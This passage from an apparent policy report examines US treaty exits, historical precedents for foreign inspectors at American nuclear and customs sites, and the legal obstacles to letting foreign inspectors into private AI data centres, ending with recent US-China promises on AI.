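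Democrats won control of Congress in November and will have about eight weeks in power before the exit takes effect. They could pass a law against it, but Trump could veto the law. An 18-member House delegation went to the November talks in Turkey to press for cooperation. The visit did not change the country's legal status (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026).

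Leaving the convention would also make it harder for a future president to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to parties to the convention. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, has argued that the Senate's original consent lets a president rejoin a treaty without a new vote, but no court has ruled on the question. If she is wrong, the next president would need the votes of 67 senators to rejoin a treaty that Trump left without a Senate vote.

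### What makes a commitment last longer

The effect of exit clauses is the easiest to measure.

| Agreement | Senate approval? | Notice of withdrawal | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan defence treaty | Yes | December 1978 | 31 December 1979 |
| INF Treaty | Yes | February 2019 | August 2019 |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | No | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Yes | May 2020 | November 2020 |
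| Paris Agreement, second exit | No | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Yes | 27 February 2026 | Due 27 February 2027 |

In each case, the agreement's notice period determined how quickly the United States could leave. The United States left two Senate-approved arms control treaties in half the time it needed to leave the Paris Agreement, which the Senate never voted on. If the Paris Agreement had required only six months' notice, with no waiting period, Trump could have left it by the end of 2017.

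These are strong grounds for thinking that a slow exit clause delays the legal end of a commitment, but much weaker grounds for thinking it changes what a hostile administration does in the meantime. Negotiators also cannot lengthen the notice period indefinitely, because governments want to be able to leave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found exit clauses throughout international agreements, and Koremenos later found them in about 70 per cent of her worldwide sample.

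A statute offers firmer protection when it requires something specific, because a president cannot repeal it. The Taiwan Relations Act, for example, has lasted through every presidency since Carter's. A statute that leaves the decision to the president offers less protection. The laws behind Obama's Paris target did not oblige Trump to pursue it.

Support from a domestic industry probably helps, but the evidence is mostly examples. The food-aid programme that produced the Taiwan agreements gave American farmers a market for their surpluses. Congress meant it to last three years, yet the United States was still making agreements under it more than a decade later. Trump repeatedly threatened to leave NAFTA, on which many American companies and farmers relied, but he renegotiated it instead. A coalition of business and state leaders also opposed leaving the climate convention, but it did not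 stop him. Industries that benefit from an agreement have to compete for influence with others that would gain if it ended.

The evidence that money already spent keeps a president in an agreement is even weaker. The United States carried out a uranium purchase agreement with Russia for two decades under three presidents, and Ronald Reagan kept the Algiers Accords, which had set aside Iranian money to pay American claimants. But the United States still stood to gain from both arrangements, so their survival does not show that past spending mattered. A president who thinks the rest of an agreement is bad has little reason to continue it because of money he cannot recover.

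There is good evidence that other members can keep an agreement going after the United States leaves. The Paris Agreement continued after the first American exit, so Biden could rejoin it. Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that 197 nations were represented at the November talks, and that some participants were already looking ahead to an American return after the 2028 election. The INF Treaty had no comparable group to preserve it, and the JCPOA's other members could not make up for American sanctions.

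There is less evidence that the other members can persuade a president to stay. Leaving does seem to reduce later cooperation. Schmidt, a political scientist, studied treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a country leaves one, the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. If a president left in his first year, his successor would face much of that decline.

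## Have foreign inspectors worked in the United States without a treaty?

Foreign officials have inspected American sites several times under arrangements that the Senate never approved as treaties. Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada, Russia gained access to private fuel factories in five states, and Mexican customs officers have checked air cargo in Texas.

| Arrangement | Legal form | American sites | Who ran the sites | When |
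| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Executive agreement | Nevada Test Site | The Department of Energy | 1988 |
| Uranium purchase | Executive agreement, with a memorandum, a protocol and annexes | Two enrichment plants and five fuel factories | USEC (state-owned until 1998) and private fuel companies | From 1996 until at least 2013 |
| Container inspections | Declaration of principles with Japan; partnership arrangement with Canada | Seaports, including Los Angeles/Long Beach, Newark and Seattle | Public port authorities | Under way by 2004 |
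| Air cargo inspections | Memorandum of understanding with Mexico | Laredo International Airport, Texas | The city of Laredo | Formal pilot from 2015 |

### A Soviet team at the Nevada Test Site

In the mid-1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. More than a decade later neither treaty was in force, largely because the two governments disagreed about how to measure a blast.

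American officials wanted to lower a cable into a hole a few yards from the bomb. The explosion destroys the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens shows the strength of the shock wave. This method is accurate, but it brings foreign technicians very close to a weapons test. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which work from thousands of miles away. The American government thought those readings could be wrong by as much as 100 per cent.

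The United States and the Soviet Union decided to try both methods on one explosion in each country. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. A White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) calls the experiment the result of "a U.S.-Soviet agreement" and traces it to the December 1987 Washington summit. Ronald Reagan needed no new law to admit the visitors because his Department of Energy operated the site.

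Soviet visitors arrived before anyone had signed the agreement. A delegation came in January 1988 to gather technical and logistical information, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Complete Historic Visit to U.S. Nuclear Site* reported. Technicians started work in April. By August there were 45 Soviet personnel at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. They lived in Mercury, a government outpost in the desert, and commuted 35 miles to the shaft. The United States conducted six other nuclear tests while they were there and kept the Soviet personnel in Mercury during each one.

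The rules of the experiment filled 105 pages. Each side could search the other's belongings without restriction. Guards fenced off the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb, and Americans could not enter the Soviet trailer camp in Nevada uninvited. In July, Soviet inspectors at the Semipalatinsk test site found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates packed by three Americans. The State Department said the three would not go back.

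The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August, and the Soviet Union hosted the second in September. The two treaties entered into force in 1990, after the Senate approved them.

The experiment is strong evidence that a president can bring a rival's scientists into one of the country's most secret sites without a Senate vote. It is weaker evidence about regular inspections, because the Soviet team came to measure a single explosion the United States had staged for the purpose. The Reagan administration also wanted Soviet consent to routine use of the cable method, which it sought through the treaties.

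Some Soviet scientists took part in research near the nuclear test site in Nevada without any agreement between the governments. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged a private experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They planned to set off up to 15 tons of TNT and record the tremors at seismic stations around the test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*.

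### Russian monitors at American uranium plants

The uranium deal is the better precedent because it lasted much longer and covered private companies. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons, after Russia had diluted it into fuel for power plants. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) put Russia's expected income at about $12 billion over 20 years.

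Both governments wanted to check what happened to the material. The United States wanted to know that it really came from weapons, and Russia wanted to know that the Americans were making it into reactor fuel and not into new weapons. They set out the monitoring rights in four layers:

1. The *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* (1993) took effect when the two governments signed it on 18 February. It required them to settle monitoring measures before concluding a purchase contract. Either could end the agreement on 12 months' notice, and American spending under it depended on available funds.
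2. A memorandum of September 1993 gave each side's monitors the right to watch the processing, review records and request samples.
3. A protocol of March 1994 named the plants.
4. Technical annexes, 16 of them signed between 1995 and 1998, fixed the details for each site.

These were binding executive agreements. The memorandum and the protocol use "shall" throughout and took effect on signature, and Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* includes the protocol. Congress did not approve them as a treaty, but it funded the monitoring programme. The Department of Energy spent about $44 million on it from 1994 to 1998, including about 35 per cent on American monitoring visits and a permanent office in Russia.

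The uranium first arrived at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio, and from there went to five fuel factories: Westinghouse's in South Carolina, General Electric's in North Carolina, Framatome's in Virginia, ABB's in Missouri and Siemens's in Washington State. USEC, which operated the Portsmouth plant, was owned by the government until it was privatized in July 1998. Portsmouth stopped processing the Russian uranium in May 2001, and the work and the monitors' access moved to another USEC plant in Paducah, Kentucky, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explains.

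Under the Portsmouth annex of December 1996, Russia could keep up to four permanent monitors there, with no more than three inside the plant at once. It could also send up to seven extra people for as many as six visits a year, each lasting no more than five working days. The monitors could:

- check the serial numbers and seals on the uranium cylinders, and have their own seals attached
- test the enrichment of the uranium with American or Russian portable instruments
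- watch workers take and analyse samples
- examine the plant's accounting and shipping records
- use an office next to the production buildings

The United States kept a good deal of control. Russia had to give 30 working days' notice of a visit and choose its monitors from a list of no more than 100 names, and the United States could object to names on the list. The plant could require escorts, and only its own staff could handle the containers and equipment. The monitors had to keep what they learned confidential, and Russia could not use it for commercial advantage.

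Access to the private factories was narrower. A February 1998 draft of the relevant annex allowed ten visits a year, with no more than two to any one factory. The monitors could enter the areas where factories received, stored and shipped Russian uranium, but the draft gave them no general right to move around the production lines. They had no rights outside the factories, and Benton, Decman and Leich (2005), in *Transparency*, note that Russia could not monitor the power stations that used the fuel.

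### How much Russia used its access

Russia set up a permanent office at Portsmouth, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. Officials from Moscow visited much less often than the annexes allowed. GAO counted seven visits to American facilities from 1996 to 1998. American monitors made 50 visits to Russian plants between February 1996 and March 1999 and staffed a permanent office at one of them.

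The gap then widened. American monitors were due to make 24 trips to Russia in 2005. That October, seven Russians spent two weeks at Paducah and at the factories in Richland, Washington, and Wilmington, North Carolina. Benton and his colleagues call this the fifth Russian monitoring visit to the United States, so they must have counted differently from GAO.

Russia probably had little reason to come more often. Portsmouth plant representatives told GAO that their federal licence prohibited them from making weapons-grade uranium, and the United States no longer needed any for new weapons. The deal therefore shows that an executive agreement can create a right to inspect private American factories, but it is much weaker evidence of how companies would cope with inspectors who came every month and expected to find cheating.

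The final Russian shipment was due in December 2013, but monitoring in the United States was to continue until the last uranium had left the American plants. Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, expected USEC to finish its deliveries to the fuel factories in 2015. Under a closing annex signed in February 2013, Russia could make a final visit to each site and then had 75 days to raise questions about the final documents.

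### Foreign customs officers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began stationing customs officers at foreign ports to find dangerous containers before they sailed. Under the programme, called the Container Security Initiative, partner countries could send officers to American ports to screen cargo bound for their own territory. By August 2004, Japanese officers were working at Los Angeles/Long Beach and Canadian officers at Newark and Seattle, according to USINFO (2004), a State Department information service. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Container Security Initiative* describes the programme as reciprocal.

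MarineLink's *Japan Joins Container Security Initiative* reported that Japan joined in 2002 through a "declaration of principles" that covered a pilot. The Canada Border Services Agency (2005) announced a "partnership arrangement" in October 2005, more than a year after Canadian officers had started work. These names suggest that both arrangements were political commitments, but they do not prove it.

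Mexican customs officers have cleared goods on American soil. The Texas Tribune (2014) reported that their station at Laredo International Airport had been open for more than a year, while a matching American station in Mexico had stalled because American officers wanted to carry weapons.

In October 2015 Mexico's finance secretary and the US secretary of homeland security signed a memorandum of understanding that set up three six-month pilots, one in Laredo and two in Mexico. At Laredo, Mexican officers reviewed cargo manifests and could pull out suspicious shipments before loading, according to FreightWaves' *Collaboration on the southern border*. Only companies in the car, electronics and aerospace industries could take part, and each had to agree to let both countries' officers process its goods, the Government of Mexico said. The arrangement seems to have outlasted the pilot, because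 Laredo International Airport's *Federal Inspection Service* lists Mexican customs under a name the agency adopted only in the 2020s.

These officers had a much easier job than arms inspectors. Exporters had already chosen to send their goods to the officers' country, and would have faced its customs checks on arrival anyway. A company that didn't want Mexican officers to open its crates in Texas could have them inspected in Mexico instead.

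### Inspections that the Senate approved

Treaties have allowed more intrusive monitoring. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors could watch the gate of a private missile plant in Magna, Utah, around the clock for up to 13 years. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* is the official history of the early inspections. START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, also provided for continuous monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened private chemical plants to international inspectors, though Congress had to pass a separate law on search warrants. The United States also accepted IAEA safeguards by treaty, including the Additional Protocol, although a U.S. Senate report notes that it had no obligation to do so as a nuclear-weapon state. The wording of inspectors' rights hardly depends on whether the agreement is a treaty. In START's inspection protocol, the U.S. and Soviet governments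 promised that each side "shall facilitate" inspections, and the uranium protocol uses the same words for monitoring visits.

### Did access depend on the owner's consent?

The uranium deal shows that executive agreements can support real access, since it gave Russian monitors a binding right to enter named American plants with their own instruments. It is less clear whether this worked only because the visits were narrow in scope, reciprocal and welcome to the plants' operators.

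The visits were narrow in scope. The Soviet team measured one explosion, the Russian monitors followed one supply of uranium, and the customs officers looked at cargo going to their own countries. The sites could still be important, as the Nevada experiment shows, but none of these agreements let foreigners search the United States for something it had not declared.

The narrowness was partly deliberate. *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, says negotiators designed the uranium deal to avoid the rigid verification procedures of earlier treaties. As a result, the United States had weaker access in Russia. Its monitors could not enter the plants where Russia took warheads apart. Russian officials told GAO that such access would have to come through other arms control agreements, and American officials agreed that it would be difficult to get without one. The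 main obstacle was that both countries kept weapon designs secret, so a president could probably have negotiated broader access by executive agreement if both governments had wanted it.

Reciprocity mattered less than the formal terms suggest. It helped win support for the agreements, and the United States could hardly have sent monitors into closed Russian cities while refusing Russian visits to Ohio. But an offer of equal access seems to have been enough, since the two countries used their uranium monitoring rights very unevenly and the Mexican station at Laredo ran for over a year with no American counterpart.

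The evidence is strongest for the owner's consent. The federal government ran the Nevada site. USEC bought and resold the Russian uranium, and Benton and his colleagues say the sales contract depended on the monitoring. If the governments could not agree on a proposed change to the monitoring within a year, either could stop placing or accepting delivery orders. The fuel factories earned money by processing the uranium. At Laredo, the exporters signed up voluntarily.

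The fuel companies offer the closest test of whether inspections work when owners are unwilling, but it is a weak one. They also needed federal licences to handle uranium, so they had reason to cooperate with the government even if they disliked the visits. Under the draft annex, the factories "shall facilitate" monitoring, but the companies were not parties to it, and a promise between two governments does not clearly oblige a private firm to admit monitors. The published accounts of the programme do not describe any company refusing. If one had, the government could have sent the Russian uranium to a more willing factory.

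## What would inspectors need under American law to enter a private data centre?

If the president signed an executive agreement letting foreign inspectors check large AI computing sites, a company that trains AI models in a private data centre could still legally refuse to let them in. The agreement would bind the US government, but the company would not have signed it, and no American law orders the company to comply.

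Some of the legal obstacles would remain even if the company changed its mind.

| Obstacle | If the company consents | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on searches | No warrant needed | A new statute, and normally a warrant |
| Trade secrets | The company can negotiate secrecy terms | The company can seek compensation under existing law |
| Export controls | The executive branch can license access under existing statutes | The same |
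| Inspectors' immunity | Existing law covers some inspectors, but a new organisation would need Congress | The same |
| Money | Congress must have appropriated it | The same |
| State law | Few conflicts | A new statute, to override the owner's right to exclude people |

### Why the president cannot order the gate open

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A foreign inspector acting alone would not violate it, but if federal officials forced the company to let him in, a court would almost certainly treat the visit as a government search.

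An executive agreement cannot remove this protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the government relied partly on an agreement with Britain to defend before the U.S. Supreme Court its court-martial of Clarice Covert for murdering her husband, an air force sergeant, in England. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four justices that no agreement with another country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. Two more justices agreed only that the military could not try civilians for capital crimes in peacetime. A majority endorsed Black's rule in a 1988 case about protests outside embassies.

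In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to admit a housing inspector. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that the city could justify one for a whole area by the age and condition of its buildings, without evidence against a particular tenant. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, the Court extended the warrant requirement to a locked commercial warehouse.

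In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about an electrical and plumbing business, the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter if the owner objected, even though Congress had authorised them to enter without one. They could get a warrant by showing that they had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

An AI inspection programme could easily meet this standard, since inspectors could pick declared data centres at random or in order of size without suspecting anyone of cheating. But a judge can issue an administrative warrant only to enforce an inspection power that a legislature has created, and Congress has created none for AI training. An ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Training a large model is not a federal crime, and the president cannot make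 it one through an international agreement.

The Supreme Court does allow inspections without warrants in a few "closely regulated" industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned police who searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without warrants are necessary to make the regulation work.
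3. The law gives owners protections comparable to a warrant, by telling them that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to the exception, saying it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show police their guest records on demand, because owners had no chance for a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing.

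Government lawyers could reasonably argue that training powerful AI models is much more dangerous than running a hotel, but the exception also depends on a body of regulation that AI companies do not yet face at the federal level. Uranium fuel factories, which need federal licences, would be better candidates for the exception.

Inspectors could learn some things without entering a data centre. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that environmental officials had not conducted a search when they photographed a chemical plant from an aircraft. Inspectors could presumably photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines the same way. But the Court suggested that more advanced surveillance might need a warrant, and aerial photographs would not show what a company was training.

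### How Congress did it for chemical weapons

The United States faced this problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate consented to the treaty in April 1997, but chemical companies had no domestic legal duty to admit inspectors until Congress passed an implementing statute in October 1998. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* describes the statute as authorising the government to require declarations and access for inspections. The Commerce Department obtains and carries out inspection warrants.

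Under the inspection provisions in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the government must first ask for consent, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The next step depends on the type of inspection.

For a *routine inspection* of a declared plant, the government applies for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if an official swears to a list of facts, including that the convention covers the plant and that inspectors chose it properly. For lower-risk chemicals, a computer can choose the plant at random. The act also limits most plants to two routine inspections a year and caps some categories of plant at 20 inspections a year nationwide.

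For a *challenge inspection*, which another government requests because it suspects a violation, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The foreign government's evidence may not meet that standard, and intelligence agencies may be unwilling to show a judge how they got it. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so American courts had no chance to test the procedure.

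A person who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law. This prohibition matters mainly once the government has a warrant, because owners can refuse consent. The original civil penalty was up to $25,000 for each violation, which would do little to deter a company that spends billions of dollars on data centres.

Congress also limited what inspectors can see and take. They may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. No laboratory outside the country may analyse a sample collected in the United States. The president may refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

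An AI statute could copy most of the procedure, but not all of these exclusions. An inspector barred from seeing research data might be able to count chips but would struggle to check how the company was using them. Lawmakers would have to decide which training records, code and test results inspectors could see.

The distinction between routine and challenge inspections reflects a problem that David Koplow, a law professor, identified a decade earlier in *Arms Control Inspection* (Koplow, 1988). He examined the more intrusive inspections that American and Soviet negotiators were then considering, and concluded that the Constitution allowed many of them, required a warrant for some, and prohibited others. He wanted negotiators to consider the Fourth Amendment before making promises to other countries. His advice applies especially to a promise of access to any suspicious building at any time,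 because even a new statute could not guarantee that a judge would find probable cause.

### Trade secrets and compensation

A company may object more to what the inspector learns than to the visit itself. A competitor that obtained the company's model weights, the numbers set during training, could run the model without paying to develop it.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's protection for private property can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law required the agency to keep such data confidential if the company marked it as a trade secret. The Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years, or using it to help a competitor, could require compensation. But Monsanto could not claim compensation for data it submitted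 after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because it knew the new rules and chose to register its products anyway.

A government that wants to limit its costs should therefore set the terms of disclosure before it collects the information, and promise no more secrecy than it can deliver. It is less certain that the government could make disclosure a condition of permission to train a model, because in a 2015 case about raisin growers the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell an ordinary product as a special government benefit.

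Physical entry can require compensation too. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court said that takings would generally not include ordinary health and safety inspections or access that the government reasonably requires in return for a permit. AI inspectors would fit the health and safety exception better if they were enforcing a safety law than if they came only to reassure another government.

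The president does not need new legislation to compensate companies for inspections, because a company can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims and a permanent fund pays judgments against the government. But a company's ability to recover money afterwards does not authorise the inspection itself, and compensation for a leaked model could be enormous.

### Export controls

Under the Commerce Department's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing it to an inspector from China in a Texas data centre might therefore require the same licence as sending it to China.

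What the inspector can see without a licence depends on what counts as a release. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, nor is having potential access to technology. The inspector could therefore probably walk past racks of chips or read an electricity meter without a licence. Copying a controlled model's weights or reading controlled source code would probably count as a release.

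The law is less clear on testing a model by sending it questions. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the restrictions could also apply to companies whose foreign employees used the models indirectly through internal tools. A lawsuit filed on 23 June argued that the department had no authority to treat answering a user's questions as an export.

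The department's best argument is that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay found this unconvincing because users never see the weights or the code. It also noted that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison makes the department's position look weak. The department partly lifted the restrictions in late June (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*) and removed the rest on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so the dispute faded before a court could settle it.

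Export controls are the easiest obstacle for a president to clear, because the executive branch writes the rules and issues the licences under powers Congress has already granted. The Commerce Department has a licence exception covering certain exports for international nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. It could write a similar one for AI inspections, though a later president could withdraw it just as easily.

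### Immunity for inspectors

Inspectors usually want protection from lawsuits and arrest for their official work. Without it, a company could sue an inspector for reporting a violation, or a local prosecutor could charge him with trespassing.

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the president grant this protection by executive order. Employees of a designated organisation cannot face legal proceedings over their official acts unless the organisation waives their immunity. But the president can designate an organisation only if the United States participates in it under a treaty or an act of Congress, and an act that only funds participation is enough. The IAEA qualifies, whereas a new AI agency that the president joined by executive agreement alone would not qualify until Congress authorised or funded American participation.

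The State Department could accept a foreign government's own inspectors as embassy staff under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which the United States has ratified. The president could do this without Congress, though full diplomatic immunity is much broader than inspectors need.

Immunity makes the trade-secret problem worse because prosecutors might be unable to charge an immune inspector who copied a model's weights, even though stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. The government could expel him or ask his employer to waive immunity. Congress anticipated this problem in the chemical weapons act by letting owners bring claims against the United States if an international inspector's actions took their property.

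### Money and state law

Officials can spend existing funds on escorts and preparation if these fall within the purpose of the appropriation. Dues to a new international agency would need an appropriation that covers them. Congress may also have to help the companies. In 1999 it set up a two-year reimbursement scheme connected with chemical weapons inspections, under the heading "Protection of United States Companies" (*22 U.S.C. Chapter 75*).

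State law gives a data centre company its ordinary right to keep strangers off its property. A president could not safely assume that the Supreme Court's rulings on foreign claims would let an executive agreement override that right. A federal statute could override it, because valid federal law takes precedence over state law.

State AI laws are a smaller problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not bar foreign inspectors or give them a right of entry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the act will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. If inspectors and state officials wanted different records from the same company, the company could usually supply both.

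The federal government has shown it will challenge state rules it dislikes. The Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In September 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

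### What the government could use in December 2026

Consent is the simplest way for inspectors to enter, and AI companies have already accepted some outside scrutiny. In September, the White House announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

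Six companies signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies would also choose and pay the auditors, which makes them very different from foreign inspectors.

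The AI company may not control the building either. Microsoft and Amazon, which run data centres that other AI developers use, are not among the six. An inspector might need the consent of both the owner and the tenant.

*Voluntary testing agreements* give American officials access to the models. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, developers may provide versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Such testing could be more informative than a tour of the data centre, but the agreements do not give foreign inspectors access to either the data centre or the models.

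Donald Trump ordered officials in June to design a wider voluntary framework. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute authorising it.

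The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the administration would have to change its rules before a company could admit foreign testers.

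The government can put a lot of pressure on companies that hesitate. It imposed the export restrictions on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming mandatory licensing. In October, the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Information reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* that Michael, a senior defence official and member of the task force, had threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate. Such pressure might persuade a company to admit an inspector. But if the company refused and went to court, officials would still need to show a legal basis for the restriction.

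*Government contracts* are a more reliable source of access because the company agrees to the terms. AI companies value this business, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes them pitching safety ideas to keep federal contracts coming. A new contract could require access for inspectors, but a company could turn it down, and the clause would not bind a landlord who had not signed. Congress has limited this tactic before, in the chemical weapons act, which forbids the government to make anyone give up constitutional rights connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention in return for a contract or other benefit. No such ban applies to AI inspections, though a company could still argue that the condition was unconstitutional.

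*Licence conditions* are a limited basis for inspection because AI developers do not need a federal licence to train models. The Commerce Department could attach conditions to a licence for exporting chips or technology, but a company that exported no controlled items would not need one.

The *Defense Production Act* of 1950 comes closest to an existing power of entry. It lets the president inspect a company's records, "premises or property" when necessary to administer or enforce the act. The Biden administration used it to make AI developers report their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), under an order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The act came up again a year later in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models (Grantham-Philips 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

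A president could plausibly use this power to send American officials into a data centre as part of a study of the country's defence industry. If the company refused, the officials would probably still need a warrant, as the inspectors in *Barlow's* did. Bringing in foreign inspectors to check an international promise would stretch the act much further, because Congress wrote it to support national defence. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have already turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Its past use on other subjects does not show that a court would accept this one, and most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

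*A federal law on frontier AI* could fill most of these gaps, but Congress has not passed one. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three more detailed proposals that were before Congress in early December:

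- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations for testing.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

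All three bills would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to get inspectors into data centres, but even if Congress passed it immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act's licences would help the government argue that AI is a closely regulated industry. The inspectors under the SAFE AI Act would be American officials, and as Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, none would give foreign inspectors a right of entry.

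## Could an AI inspection regime rest on these instruments?

The United States and China have made three notable promises to each other about AI since 2024, but none lets either government inspect anything. They would therefore have to create an inspection regime almost from scratch.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, both leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that this was not a formal agreement. Each government thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons, and neither made its commitment conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

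Donald Trump went a little further in September 2026. At a summit in Washington, he and Xi agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry issued its own one-page statement, which Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described as light on details. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

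The third promise followed a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said the promise covered "any military decisions", then that it ruled out launching a "major military operation" without a human. A single drone strike might fall under the first description but not the second. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the promise would work.

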